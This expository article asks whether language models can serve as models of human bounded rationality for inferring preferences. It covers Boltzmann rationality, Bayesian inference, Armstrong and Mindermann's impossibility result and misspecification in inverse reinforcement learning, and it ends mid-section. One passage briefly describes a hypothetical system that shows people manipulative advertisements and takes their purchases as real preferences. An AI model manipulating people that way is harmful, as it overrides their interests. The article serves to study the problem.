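# Language models as models of human bounded rationality for inferring preferences

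## What is a model of human bounded rationality, and why does inferring preferences need one?

Bounded rationality is decision-making by agents with limited time, information and computation, whose choices depart from the best available ones in partly predictable ways. A model of bounded rationality describes how a person's wants lead to actions under those limits, precisely enough to calculate with. Economists use such models to estimate what people value from what they buy, and AI researchers use them to build systems that learn someone's goals by watching that person act. Existing models each cover only part of human behaviour. Large language models might provide a better one, because they learn to predict text from very large collections of human writing, which record many human decisions, including foolish ones.

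### Limits, bias and noise

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon challenged his discipline's idea of "economic man", a decision-maker with nearly complete knowledge, stable preferences and enough computing skill to always find the best option. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such calculations in choices of any complexity. In one example, he estimated from two middle-game chess positions that sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10^24 legal variations. A player who looks only for clearly won positions, and checks the opponent's replies to the promising moves, can examine fewer than 100.

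The term "bounded rationality" came two years later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. Simon's alternative to finding the best option was satisficing, which means going through the options until one meets a preset threshold. He gave the example of a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller has to answer each before seeing the next. The seller may take $16,000 on Monday even though another buyer would have offered $25,000 on Friday. An observer who assumed the seller knew the whole market would wrongly conclude that the seller didn't care about the other $9,000, and could not discover the mistake from the record of the sale.

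Stopping short of the best option is not always an error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the statistician Leonard Savage on a person who must bet money on a remote digit of pi. A perfectly rational agent would compute the digit, but doing so is a waste if it costs more than the prize.

Departures from the best choice can be biased, noisy or both. A bias recurs in the same direction. For example, a commuter who allows ten minutes every morning for a fifteen-minute walk to the station is biased. Noise is variation in the choices that the same person, or similar people, make when facing the same problem. A diner who orders soup on one visit and salad on the next, from the same menu and with the same appetite, is noisy. Collins points out in *Noise* that people often draw different conclusions from the same information on different occasions. Biased errors are easier to predict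 than noisy ones. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, illustrates this with teams of target shooters. When a team's shots all land off-centre in the same place, there is probably a cause, such as a bent gunsight, and the next shot will probably land there too. When the shots scatter around the bull's-eye, an observer knows very little about where the next one will land.

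### From wants to choices

Three terms make this exact. A utility, or reward function, is a numerical description of what a person wants. A policy describes what the person does, or with what probability, in each situation. Between them stands the rationality model, a rule that takes a utility and a situation and returns choice probabilities, mistakes included:

utility + situation → rationality model → choice probabilities

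In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call the rationality model a planner and write p(R) = π, where R is the reward function, p is the planner and π is the policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, irrationality and bias. Only the policy is observable.

The most common rationality model is Boltzmann rationality, under which a person chooses an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its utility. For two options A and B with utilities uA and uB it gives

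P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(uA − uB)))

The number b sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At b = 0 the person chooses at random, and as b grows they get closer to always picking the better option. With b = 1 and a utility difference of 2, P(A) is 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 0.88, so the person picks the worse option about 12% of the time. If the difference is only 0.2, P(A) drops to 0.55, and they pick the worse option 45% of the time. Mistakes that lose a lot of utility are therefore rarer than mistakes that lose a little, which is a good part of the formula's appeal.

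One drawback of this model is that its predictions depend only on the product of b and the utility difference. In the model, a careful person with mild preferences (b = 1, difference 2) chooses exactly like a careless person with strong preferences (b = 0.5, difference 4).

Economists and machine-learning researchers arrived at this formula separately. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both literatures. Inverse reinforcement learning is the machine-learning name for inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. In the economists' version, the person always chooses the best option, and the choices look random because they depend on facts the observer cannot see. The diner who switched from soup to salad, for example, may have had soup for lunch. The same probabilities can therefore represent either error or hidden reasons, and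 an observer cannot tell which from the formula alone.

Boltzmann rationality accounts for random errors in people's choices but not systematic ones. Under this model, a person choosing between A and B is more likely to pick A exactly when A has the higher utility. If someone picks the worse option seven times in ten, an observer using this model will therefore conclude that the person prefers the worse option. Richer models, such as prospect theory, add specific distortions in how people treat losses and probabilities.

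### From choices back to wants

Predicting choices from wants is forward modelling; inferring wants from choices is inverse modelling. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, set out the standard link between them, which is Bayes' rule:

P(u | choice) = P(choice | u) × P(u) / P(choice)

P(u) is the probability the observer gave to a utility u before seeing the choice, and P(u | choice) is the probability afterwards. P(choice) is the chance of seeing that choice, averaged over all the utilities the person might have. The likelihood, P(choice | u), is how probable the choice would be if the person had utility u. This likelihood is the rationality model, and the observer can't calculate P(u | choice) without it.

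What an observer infers from a choice depends on the observer's model of how the person chooses. Suppose a visitor takes tea rather than coffee from a tray, and the observer initially considers it equally likely that the visitor values tea 2 units above coffee or coffee 2 units above tea. Under Boltzmann rationality with b = 1, the likelihoods of the choice are 0.88 and 0.12, so the probability that the visitor prefers tea rises from 0.5 to 0.88. Now suppose instead that the visitor takes the nearer cup nine times in ten, whatever is in it, and that the tea was nearer. Both likelihoods are then 0.9, and the probability stays at 0.5. More observations of the same kind only make an observer who uses the Boltzmann model more confident. After ten such days, that observer puts the odds on tea at about 485 million to one, while an observer who knows about the habit still considers the two preferences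 equally likely.

It is unclear where the rationality model should come from. Filan (2020), introducing a podcast interview on the subject, pointed out that people don't pursue their goals optimally, and that nobody knows exactly how they fall short, so an observer can't simply write that into the model. Armstrong and Mindermann put the same difficulty in terms of probability, noting that the likelihood of a person's behaviour given a reward function is undefined until someone specifies how probable the various planners are.

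### How a language model puts a probability on a choice

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. To predict a choice, researchers describe the situation in words and stop where the decision would appear. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) did this with bargaining games in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*. Their text gives the rules, the person's role and the dialogue so far, and stops just before "accept" or "reject". They take the model's probabilities for those two words and divide each by their sum. If "accept" has 0.54 and "reject" has 0.36, the predicted chance of acceptance is 0.54 / 0.90, or 0.60. This works only when the decision words hold most of the probability, which depends a good deal on the wording. When Shapira and colleagues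 replaced a structured ending with a looser one, the decision words' share fell from about 90% to below 10%. Researchers can also ask the model the same question many times and count the answers.

The description can also cover a whole experiment. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of psychology experiments, marked the participants' responses, and scored language models only on how well they predicted those responses. In one transcript, the participant has to press one key for real English words and another for invented ones, but presses the key for invented words when shown *seaplane*. A good model of the participant has to give this error more probability than a good model of English would.

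A base model is a language model that has been pretrained on text but not yet trained to be an assistant. Its probabilities reflect how a piece of writing is likely to continue. A post-trained model is a base model trained further to follow instructions, please raters or reason correctly. This training changes the probabilities and rewards good answers, which need not be the answers a person would give. Most people have only used post-trained models, and so have most studies that use language models as stand-ins for people, as Binz and colleagues observe.

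### Two scores for a prediction

Researchers judge predicted probabilities mainly by two scores. Correlation measures whether predictions rise and fall together with human choices. It runs from −1 to 1 and is unaffected by the predictions' level or scale, so predictions that are far too extreme can still correlate perfectly. Negative log-likelihood is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. Lower scores are better. Since −ln(p) is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01, confident errors raise the score most.

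Take three invented problems in which 60%, 50% and 40% of people choose option A, and two models that predict those shares.

| | People choosing A | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 60% | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Problem 2 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Problem 3 | 40% | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Correlation with people | | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Negative log-likelihood | | 0.68 | 1.46 |

The models are equally good by correlation, but Model Y's negative log-likelihood is far worse than the 0.69 a coin toss would score. Model X matches the human shares exactly, so its 0.68 is the best possible score on these problems, known as the noise ceiling. This is only slightly below the coin toss score because people's choices are split almost evenly, which leaves little to predict. Small differences in this score can therefore mean more than they seem to.

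Real models show the same divergence. Liu and colleagues had language models from 2024 predict people's choices between gambles, first directly and then after writing out step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning raised the correlation with human choices in all four models they tested both ways. In three of the four, it also raised the mean squared error, which is the average squared gap between the predicted and actual shares of people choosing a gamble. Like negative log-likelihood, this measure penalizes overconfidence. For GPT-4-Turbo, the correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.63 and the error from 0.137 to 0.160. The error probably rose because the models gave the same answer on every attempt after reasoning, which made each predicted share 0 or 1.

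Overconfidence also appeared outside the laboratory. In *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026), an off-the-shelf model with 8 billion parameters predicted users' "likes" from records of their online behaviour. Its average confidence was 0.75 when it was right and 0.72 when it was wrong. Its squared error was 0.29, worse than the 0.25 it would have got from always predicting 0.5.

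*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) reports the opposite error in a comparison of a language model with people filling in a missing word. The model's probabilities correlated with the human answers at 0.49, but it mostly gave too little probability to the words people chose. Errors in either direction are serious for inferring preferences, because Bayes' rule uses the probability itself as the likelihood. Shapira and colleagues rank models by correlation and Binz and colleagues by negative log-likelihood, so a model could rank high in one study and low in the other without contradiction.

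### Three meanings of "a usable model"

The claim that language models already encode a usable model of bounded rationality can mean three things, and evidence for one does not establish the others.

A model of human bounded rationality may simply be a model that predicts people's choices. It is tested on choices absent from its training data, and the test doesn't require specifying anyone's goals. Such a model is enough for simulating the participants in an experiment, but not for inferring what they want. A model with no information about a person's goal supplies P(choice), the denominator in Bayes' rule, but the inference also requires P(choice | u), the probability of the choice given a goal u. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes a related point about building AI systems that should do better than human experts. A perfectly accurate model of human behaviour only yields a perfect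 mimic of humans. To improve on people, a system needs an account of which parts of their behaviour are mistakes.

In a more demanding sense, a model of bounded rationality predicts how a person's choices change when their goal changes. Suppose one description says that a traveller wants the cheapest flight, and an otherwise identical description says that the traveller wants the fastest. The predicted choices should differ, and so should the predicted mistakes. Someone looking for the cheapest flight may overlook the baggage fee, while someone looking for the fastest may overlook a long transfer between terminals. A model that predicts the cheapest flight in the first case and the fastest in the second responds to the goal but leaves out the bounded rationality. Bayesian inference relies on this ability because the observer has to estimate how likely the same choice would be under many different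 goals, most of which the person does not have.

Economists separate preferences from behaviour for a similar reason. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where taxes on new cars had long been among the world's highest and varied little, so past purchases alone could not show what effect a lower tax would have. Economists could calculate that effect if they had estimated drivers' preferences. Unlike the traveller's preferences, the drivers' preferences stay fixed while their circumstances change, but a summary of past choices is not enough in either case.

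Finally, the claim may mean that the model can tell a want from a mistake. People tend to give small probabilities more weight than they deserve, which helps to explain why they buy lottery tickets. On the usual reading, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, buyers misjudge the odds. On another, they understand the odds well enough and prefer to act as if a win were more likely. Both readings fit the same purchases, but a helpful assistant would explain the odds to the first kind of buyer and buy a ticket for the second. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour cannot settle such questions without a normative assumption, meaning one about what counts as a want or a mistake. They also noted that people constantly judge one another to be irrational and often agree in those judgements, so people must share some of these assumptions. Human writing contains the judgements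 as well as the choices, so a language model trained on it may have learned some of these assumptions, which a record of behaviour alone does not supply.

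## If a model predicted behaviour perfectly, would it reveal what people want?

A model that predicted behaviour perfectly would not reveal what people want without a further assumption about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann proved this for an observer who already knows a person's policy completely, as someone with a perfectly accurate language model would. Today's models are far less accurate, but the proof matters for them too, because it shows that greater accuracy alone could not remove the need for that assumption.

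### Any want can fit any behaviour

In the proof, a person moves between states and takes one of a fixed set of actions in each. A reward function R assigns every action in every state a number from −1 to 1, and a policy π specifies the action the person takes in each state. A state can include the person's whole history, so the policy can describe someone who acts differently from one day to the next, and the framework can also imitate random choice. The observer knows the policy and tries to split it into a planner p (the rationality model) and a reward function. Any pair for which p(R) = π is compatible with the policy.

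Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Complete knowledge of someone's behaviour therefore rules out no reward functions, and it rules out only those planners that could not produce π from any reward function.

Researchers already knew that behaviour leaves some doubt about rewards even when people make no systematic mistakes. Doubling every reward, for example, changes nothing about which action is best. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a more general result for an observer who knows how the person plans. The data then fix the reward only up to a term of the form

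Φ(s) − βE[Φ(s′)]

Here Φ can assign any number to each state, s is the current state, s′ is the next one, E is the average over possible next states, and β is the discount on future rewards. The later parts of the sum cancel the earlier ones, so the term adds the same amount, Φ(s), to the long-run value of every action in state s and does not change their ranking. All the rewards in this family therefore make the same behaviour optimal in that environment. By contrast, the rewards that Theorem 1 allows can make opposite behaviours optimal, and observing the person in more environments may not narrow them down.

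### Five readings of one gambler

For example, a gambler might play a game that loses money on average, leaving when ahead for the evening and playing on when behind. Most people would say that the gambler wants money but mistakenly chases losses.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three other pairs that fit any policy, which they call degenerate. The table gives all three for the gambler, followed by the ordinary reading and its negative. The numbers are the rewards for each action in each state.

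| Reading | Ahead: leave | Ahead: play on | Behind: leave | Behind: play on | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Leaves when ahead, plays on when behind, whatever the rewards |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Takes the higher number |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Takes the lower number |
| Wants money, chases losses | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher number when ahead, the lower when behind |
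| Wants to lose money | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower number when ahead, the higher when behind |

Every row produces the gambler's actual behaviour. The indifferent planner does so by definition. In the greedy row, leaving scores 1 and playing on scores 0 when the gambler is ahead, and the scores are reversed when the gambler is behind, so picking the higher score gives the actual action in both states. In the anti-greedy row, each 1 becomes −1 and the planner picks the lower score, which gives the same two actions. In the fourth row, leaving has the higher score in both states, and the planner mistakenly plays on when the gambler is behind. In the last row, the gambler is trying to lose, so playing on when behind is sensible and leaving when ahead is a mistake.

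In general, the greedy pair's reward function gives 1 to whatever the person does in each state and 0 to everything else, and its planner chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. As Armstrong said in a short talk, this would make every decision of our lives the best one we could have made.

No prediction can separate the five readings, but an assistant would act on them differently. If the greedy reading is right, the assistant should let the gambler carry on as before. If the anti-greedy reading is right, it should do the reverse, keeping the gambler at the table when ahead and taking them home when behind. If the gambler wants money, it should take them home in both cases, and if the gambler wants to lose, it should keep them at the table in both. These four policies are the only ones possible with two states and two actions, and a perfect record of the gambler's behaviour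 supports each equally well. If the indifferent reading is right, it doesn't matter what the assistant does.

### How much the ignorance can cost

An assistant can limit the damage by hedging, but only so far. Its regret is the difference between the reward that the best policy would have earned and the reward that its own policy earned. Whatever policy the assistant follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could suffer. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), and Armstrong and Mindermann carried the result over to this problem.

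The proof pairs each reward function with its negative. Suppose that leaving is worth 1 and playing on is worth −1 if the gambler wants money, and that these values are reversed if the gambler wants to lose. An assistant that always takes the gambler home has a regret of 0 in the first case and 2 in the second. If it tosses a coin to decide, it earns 0 on average in both cases, while the best policy earns 1, so its regret is 1 either way. No other mixture has a lower worst-case regret, because the two regrets always add up to 2, the gap between the best and worst policies, so the larger one is at least 1.

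*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives another small example, in which the reward lies in one of two states and the agent doesn't know which. The best it can do is alternate between them, which loses half the attainable value whichever state has the reward.

These worst-case results show that behaviour gives an assistant no protection against doing this badly, not that it will do so. Everitt and colleagues found their theorem unsurprising, because their agent sees a reward signal that may differ from the true reward in any way, which leaves the two effectively unconnected. The theorem is useful because it makes people state what connection they are assuming. A vague assumption may not be enough. In a second result, agents that knew at most two states gave a false signal could still do almost as badly as possible, because they couldn't find out which ones.

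### Why simpler explanations don't settle it

The usual remedy for results of this kind is Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main finding is that it doesn't rule out the degenerate readings, even though they look contrived. They measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

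Their argument has two parts, and only the first is a proof. No compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy, because a program that outputs the pair needs only one more instruction, "apply p to R", to output the policy. The degenerate pairs are barely more complex than the policy. The greedy pair, for example, needs only a program for π, a line that returns 1 when an action matches the output of π and 0 otherwise, and a loop that finds the action with the highest number. All three degenerate pairs are therefore nearly as simple as a compatible pair can be. Reversing both the planner and the reward, as the negative reading does, leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program, so the reading in which the gambler wants to lose money is about as simple as the one in which he wants to win it.

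How small "almost nothing" is depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if converting any compatible pair into a degenerate or negated one adds at most c to its length, and their results hold for languages in which c is small. They acknowledge that someone could invent a language in which the sensible reading of a person is the single symbol 0 and every other reading is enormously long. No settled definition of a reasonable language rules this out. But the inventor would already need to know the sensible reading, which is what the observer is trying to find out.

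Counting running time as well as length doesn't help much. The greedy pair would normally run the policy once for every action it considers, which is slow. But Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that a planner able to read the reward's program could detect that the reward is computed from the policy, and run the policy just once. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes the three standard pairs, but an observer could use the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy one in others, and so divide the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion.

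The second part of the argument is the conjecture that a sensible reading of a human being is more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann offer three reasons for it. First, a sensible reading has to include a lot of detail about biases. In one experiment on anchoring, the tendency of irrelevant numbers to sway people's estimates, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account has to give the size of this effect and explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between people and within one person, so any particular set of them adds information that the behaviour doesn't contain. Third, people have long looked for a simple method of inferring wants from behaviour without finding one.

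All three considerations suggest that the sensible reading is complex. A good objection is that human behaviour is complex too, and the question is which of the two takes the longer program. The shortest way to generate a person's behaviour may be to write down what they want and how they go about getting it. The degenerate pairs would then have to contain that program plus a few extra lines, and a search for the shortest pair would reach the sensible one first. The proved part of the argument doesn't rule this out. A few lines can matter a good deal, because the standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit of length. An explanation 20 bits longer than its rival starts out about a million times less probable.

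The objection can also be made by comparison with physics, where physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions. Physics also allows degenerate explanations, such as a law that lists everything that happens and needs no starting conditions. Few philosophers of science would conclude from this that Occam's razor fails in physics, so an argument of the same form shouldn't convince anyone that it fails for preferences.

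The comparison with physics is weaker than it looks, because physicists and assistants need different things from their theories. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* considers two theories of gravity that make the same predictions about everything. No evidence could change their relative probability, but this is harmless because both work equally well for prediction. Two readings of the gambler can also predict equally well, but the choice between them determines whether the assistant calls a taxi. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* draws a similar contrast with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we treat things as having beliefs and desires in order to predict them. An assistant looks for preferences in order to satisfy them, and the best reading for one purpose may not be the best for the other. The contrast with physics isn't complete, since physicists also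 use the division between laws and starting conditions to work out what would have happened if things had been different.

The objection therefore substantially weakens the claim that Occam's razor would choose a degenerate reading. It is less effective against the negative reading, because the last two rows of the gambler's table are equally long and differ only in their signs and in the exchange of "higher" and "lower". Even if the razor did favour the sensible reading of a real person, no test of prediction could confirm that it had.

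### Assuming that people use their limits well

A more informative starting assumption than simplicity might work better. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes resource rationality, the idea that many apparent errors come from making good use of limited time and computation. For instance, a person who acts out of habit may be avoiding the effort of planning when time is short. An observer who builds this into the planner can learn from failed plans and give more weight to decisions people thought about for longer. The paper suggests that this assumption "may avoid" the problem with assuming simplicity.

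Assuming that people use their limited resources well would count against some of the degenerate readings. An anti-greedy person would work out the best action and then avoid it, and an indifferent person would put no effort into getting what they want. The greedy reading is harder to exclude, because someone who wants only to do exactly what they do is using their resources perfectly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recognizes this difficulty in its example of a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. Unless the observer restricts what the shopper can want, a preference for apples fits the purchases no better than a desire to make exactly those purchases in that order.

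Armstrong and Mindermann also considered resource rationality, and thought it could in theory recast many biases as good solutions to the problems our ancestors faced. They doubted anyone could do this in practice. They also objected that it assumes human goals roughly match what evolution selected for, which they don't. In any case, the idea that people do reasonably well by their own standards is a normative assumption, though a plausible one.

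### Christiano's easy problem

Christiano's essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* reaches a similar conclusion without a theorem. In the easy problem, we have unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and we must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers this problem wide open.

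The hard part is modelling people's mistakes, which an assistant needs to do if it is to make better decisions than the person it learns from. Existing error models are very simple, typically random noise in the observations or something like Boltzmann rationality. Christiano objects that people are not "rational agents with some noise on top", since their decisions result from a complicated mix of processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. Listing all the ways people fall short of their goals is probably no easier than writing a complete model of their behaviour.

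The usual kind of machine learning can't supply the list either, because it trains models by rewarding accurate predictions. A model of the gambler is rewarded for predicting when the gambler will play on, whether or not playing on is a mistake. More data and larger models improve these predictions without showing which choices are mistakes. Christiano expected ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictors of human behaviour, and this problem interested him because he expected that progress to leave it unsolved.

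A complete policy covers what people do when manipulated as well as when left alone. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, observes them buying the products and infers that they really like those products. A better model would predict more precisely which advertisement works on whom. To identify a problem with using that advertisement, the system needs a reward function that stays the same when the advertisement changes behaviour.

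Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people behave nearly rationally and a simple error model is nearly right. He doubts that this extends to designing a city or running a company. He also raises the possibility that progress in cognitive science will show that the question of what a person really wants was never well defined. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof doesn't cover this possibility, because it assumes that there is a true reward function to find.

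### Judgements of error as the missing assumption

People have no more access to one another's reward functions than an AI system has, so the theorem applies to them too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that when people agree that someone is acting irrationally, they must be relying on assumptions that go beyond simplicity, and that they did not learn these assumptions from observing behaviour.

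*Normative assumptions* tries to describe some of these assumptions using three versions of an anchoring experiment. In the first, people offer more for a product after hearing a high but irrelevant number. In the second, they offer more to a seller who compliments them than to one who insults them. The third repeats the second, but the participants know that the exchange will be broadcast to the world. The change in behaviour is the same each time, but the essay classes the first as a bias, the third as perfectly rational, and the second as somewhere in between. The classifications differ because we think a person may reasonably care about public humiliation but not about a random number, so on this view rationality is largely a theory of what shouldn't affect a choice.

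Regret is another source of such judgements. Suppose the gambler says, "I was right to leave when I was ahead, and I should have left when I was behind." A perfect record of the gambler's actions could not distinguish the five readings in the table, but this statement fits only the one in which the gambler wants money and chases losses. On the greedy reading both actions were right, and on the anti-greedy reading both were wrong. If the gambler wants to lose, leaving when ahead was wrong and staying when behind was right. On the indifferent reading, neither action was better than the other.

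The gambler's statements about what he wants reveal his preferences only if the observer believes them. Speaking is also behaviour, so a sceptic can apply Theorem 1 again and suppose that the gambler wants to lose money and misreports it. Asking other people whether he is sincere raises the same problem, as *Normative assumptions* points out, because their answers may be biased too. The observer eventually has to treat certain judgements as reliable, and no amount of data can settle which ones. Observing the person's thoughts wouldn't remove the need for such assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a strong hand against a very confident opponent and decides to call the bet. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win and expect to lose because he is so confident. Her thought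 process would reveal which if the observer knew what each part of it meant, but working that out also requires interpretation.

People judge what they and others did in apologies, advice columns, novels, court judgements and match reports. A chess commentator calls losing a queen in a championship game a blunder, but readers understand without being told that a father who loses his queen to his small daughter may have done it on purpose. A model that has learned to predict such text has had to learn something about how people distinguish mistakes from deliberate choices. It could then supply the missing assumption about which choices are mistakes by estimating whether people would regard a given choice as one, even if nobody has written about it.

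The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the model would be learning from more than the kind of behaviour it has to explain. But it does mean that the model's accuracy in predicting choices is no evidence that its verdicts about mistakes are right, so those verdicts need separate tests. The user also has to decide that human judgements of error are the right standard, since a model can show that people call something a mistake without showing that it is one.

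People do not always agree on which choices are rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky on the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people's answers conflict with the standard theory of rational choice. Participants disagreed about the right answers, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A model trained on the writing of such people will have learned both views, and may give either one depending on the wording of the question.

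## How far does a wrong model of human error distort inferred preferences?

Suppose someone chooses chocolate over fruit on eight of ten evenings, and an observer who starts with even odds tries to infer which snack they prefer. The observer uses a Boltzmann model in which people choose their preferred snack with probability 0.8. Each chocolate evening multiplies the odds that the person prefers chocolate by 0.8 / 0.2, or 4, and each fruit evening divides them by 4. After ten evenings, the odds that the person prefers chocolate are 4^6, or 4,096 to 1.

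Now suppose the chocolate sits on the counter and people grab it on impulse, so that even someone who prefers fruit takes chocolate with probability 0.8. The same ten evenings then favour neither preference, because someone who prefers chocolate also takes it with probability 0.8. The table shows the cases in between, with this second probability fixed at 0.8.

| Chance that someone who prefers fruit takes chocolate | Odds that this person prefers chocolate |
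|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4,096 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 to 1 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 0.8 | 1 to 1 |

If impulse also affects people who prefer chocolate, and they take chocolate nine times in ten, the evidence favours a preference for fruit by about 1.6 to 1.

### Simulated irrationality

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much the assumed model of human error affects reward inference. They used simulated people because checking an inference about a real person's reward function would require already having a reliable way to infer it.

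Each simulated irrationality changes one part of the Bellman equation, the standard equation for planning. The equation sets the value of a situation equal to the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of the situation that follows. Replacing the best action with a Boltzmann choice produces noise. Changing the probabilities of outcomes produces optimism, pessimism or the illusion of control (the belief that chance events are more controllable than they are). Planning only a few steps ahead, or discounting the future too steeply, produces myopia. Other changes distort the size of gains and losses, or replace the total reward of an experience with that of its most intense moment.

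The simulated people acted in 20 small random environments, while an observer used Bayes' rule to choose among 64 possible reward functions. When the observer knew the exact irrationality, every type except the distortion of gains and losses had at least one setting that revealed more about the reward than perfect rationality did. This is because rational people often act the same way even when their rewards differ. For example, a rational person always chooses something of value over nothing, whether it is worth 1 or 3. A Boltzmann-rational person with b = 1 chooses it 73% of the time if it is worth 1 and 95% if it is worth 3, so an observer can infer its value from the frequency, but only if they know b.

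A driving simulation showed the same effect. A driver had to merge between two cars, and an observer had to infer which of four weights the driver put on keeping up speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four weights, so the observer's negative log-likelihood was 1.383, barely better than the 1.386 expected from guessing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake when the weight on speed was high enough, and the observer's negative log-likelihood fell to 0.690.

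These gains depended on having the right model. When the observer assumed Boltzmann rationality for people who were irrational in other ways, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. The loss in inference quality from using the wrong model was much larger than the differences between types of irrationality under the right model.

In one of their gridworlds, a person on a frozen lake can walk to a reward at the bottom of the map or one at the top. Someone who plans at most four steps ahead goes to the bottom because the top reward is more than four steps away. A Boltzmann-rational person would go there only if the top reward were not much larger. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality therefore rules out a strong preference for the top reward, even though the person may well have one.

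An imperfect model of the person's irrationality was enough for the observer to avoid the worst errors. In many cases, knowing the type of irrationality but not its strength gave much better results than assuming Boltzmann rationality. Confusing two kinds of myopia, a short planning horizon and steep discounting, also did less harm than ignoring myopia. These results suggest that approximate models of human error could be useful, but each simulated person had only one irrationality, and real people have many at once.

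### Which errors are tolerable

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out exactly which wrong assumptions about human error still let an observer with unlimited data infer an acceptable reward function. A modest standard is that the inferred reward function should have the same best policies as the true one. The Boltzmann model meets this standard if, in every situation, the actions the person is most likely to take are the ones that are best for them. This holds even if the person is far more or less careful than the observer thinks, or makes serious mistakes more often than minor ones. The condition fails for the person who prefers fruit but usually takes chocolate.

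A stricter standard requires the inferred reward function to rank all policies correctly. The Boltzmann model can still meet this standard if its value of b is wrong, but not if it is wrong in any other way. A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour fails even the modest standard if it is wrong in any way.

These results assume that the observer knows how the person discounts the future and what each action leads to. No standard model is robust to a mistake about either. This is because adding the term Φ(s) − βE[Φ(s′)] to a reward function leaves behaviour unchanged only if β is the person's real discount, which makes the term's parts cancel over time. If the observer's β is off by 0.01, a remainder of 0.01 × E[Φ(s′)] doesn't cancel. Since Φ can be arbitrarily large, this remainder can outweigh the real reward.

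Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that an arbitrarily small mistake about the discount can produce a large error in the inferred reward function. They measured errors on a scale from 0, where two reward functions rank all policies alike, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. The error can be about 0.5, which they call very large. In 2023 they had presumed that a nearly correct discount would still lead to a nearly correct reward function.

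Small errors in the choice probabilities themselves can be just as harmful. Under the Boltzmann model with b = 1, someone who values A at 0.01 more than B chooses A 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75% of the time. A model that is wrong by half a percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred preference. This hardly matters if the person is nearly indifferent, but a very careless person with a strong preference can also choose almost evenly.

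### When small errors stay small

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, though it also begins with a negative result. For any set of observed actions on a continuous scale, it is possible to construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the observer's model predicts but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. This person's behaviour differs from the model only in tiny regions around the observed actions. Hong and colleagues consider it unlikely that the differences would fall in just those places in practice.

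Their positive result bounds the damage:

average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2 / c) × D

Here D measures how wrong the model is about the person's choices given their true reward. It is the amount by which the model's negative log-likelihood exceeds the noise ceiling, averaged over the situations the person gets into. The constant c measures how sharply the log-probabilities of choices curve as the reward changes. The bound requires c to be greater than zero everywhere, a condition called strong log-concavity.

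The bound follows in three steps. Given the true reward, the model scores D worse than the noise ceiling. No reward can make the model score better than the ceiling, so the best-fitting reward beats the true one by at most D. The score worsens by at least c/2 times the squared distance from the best fit, so the true reward is at most √(2D/c) away from it.

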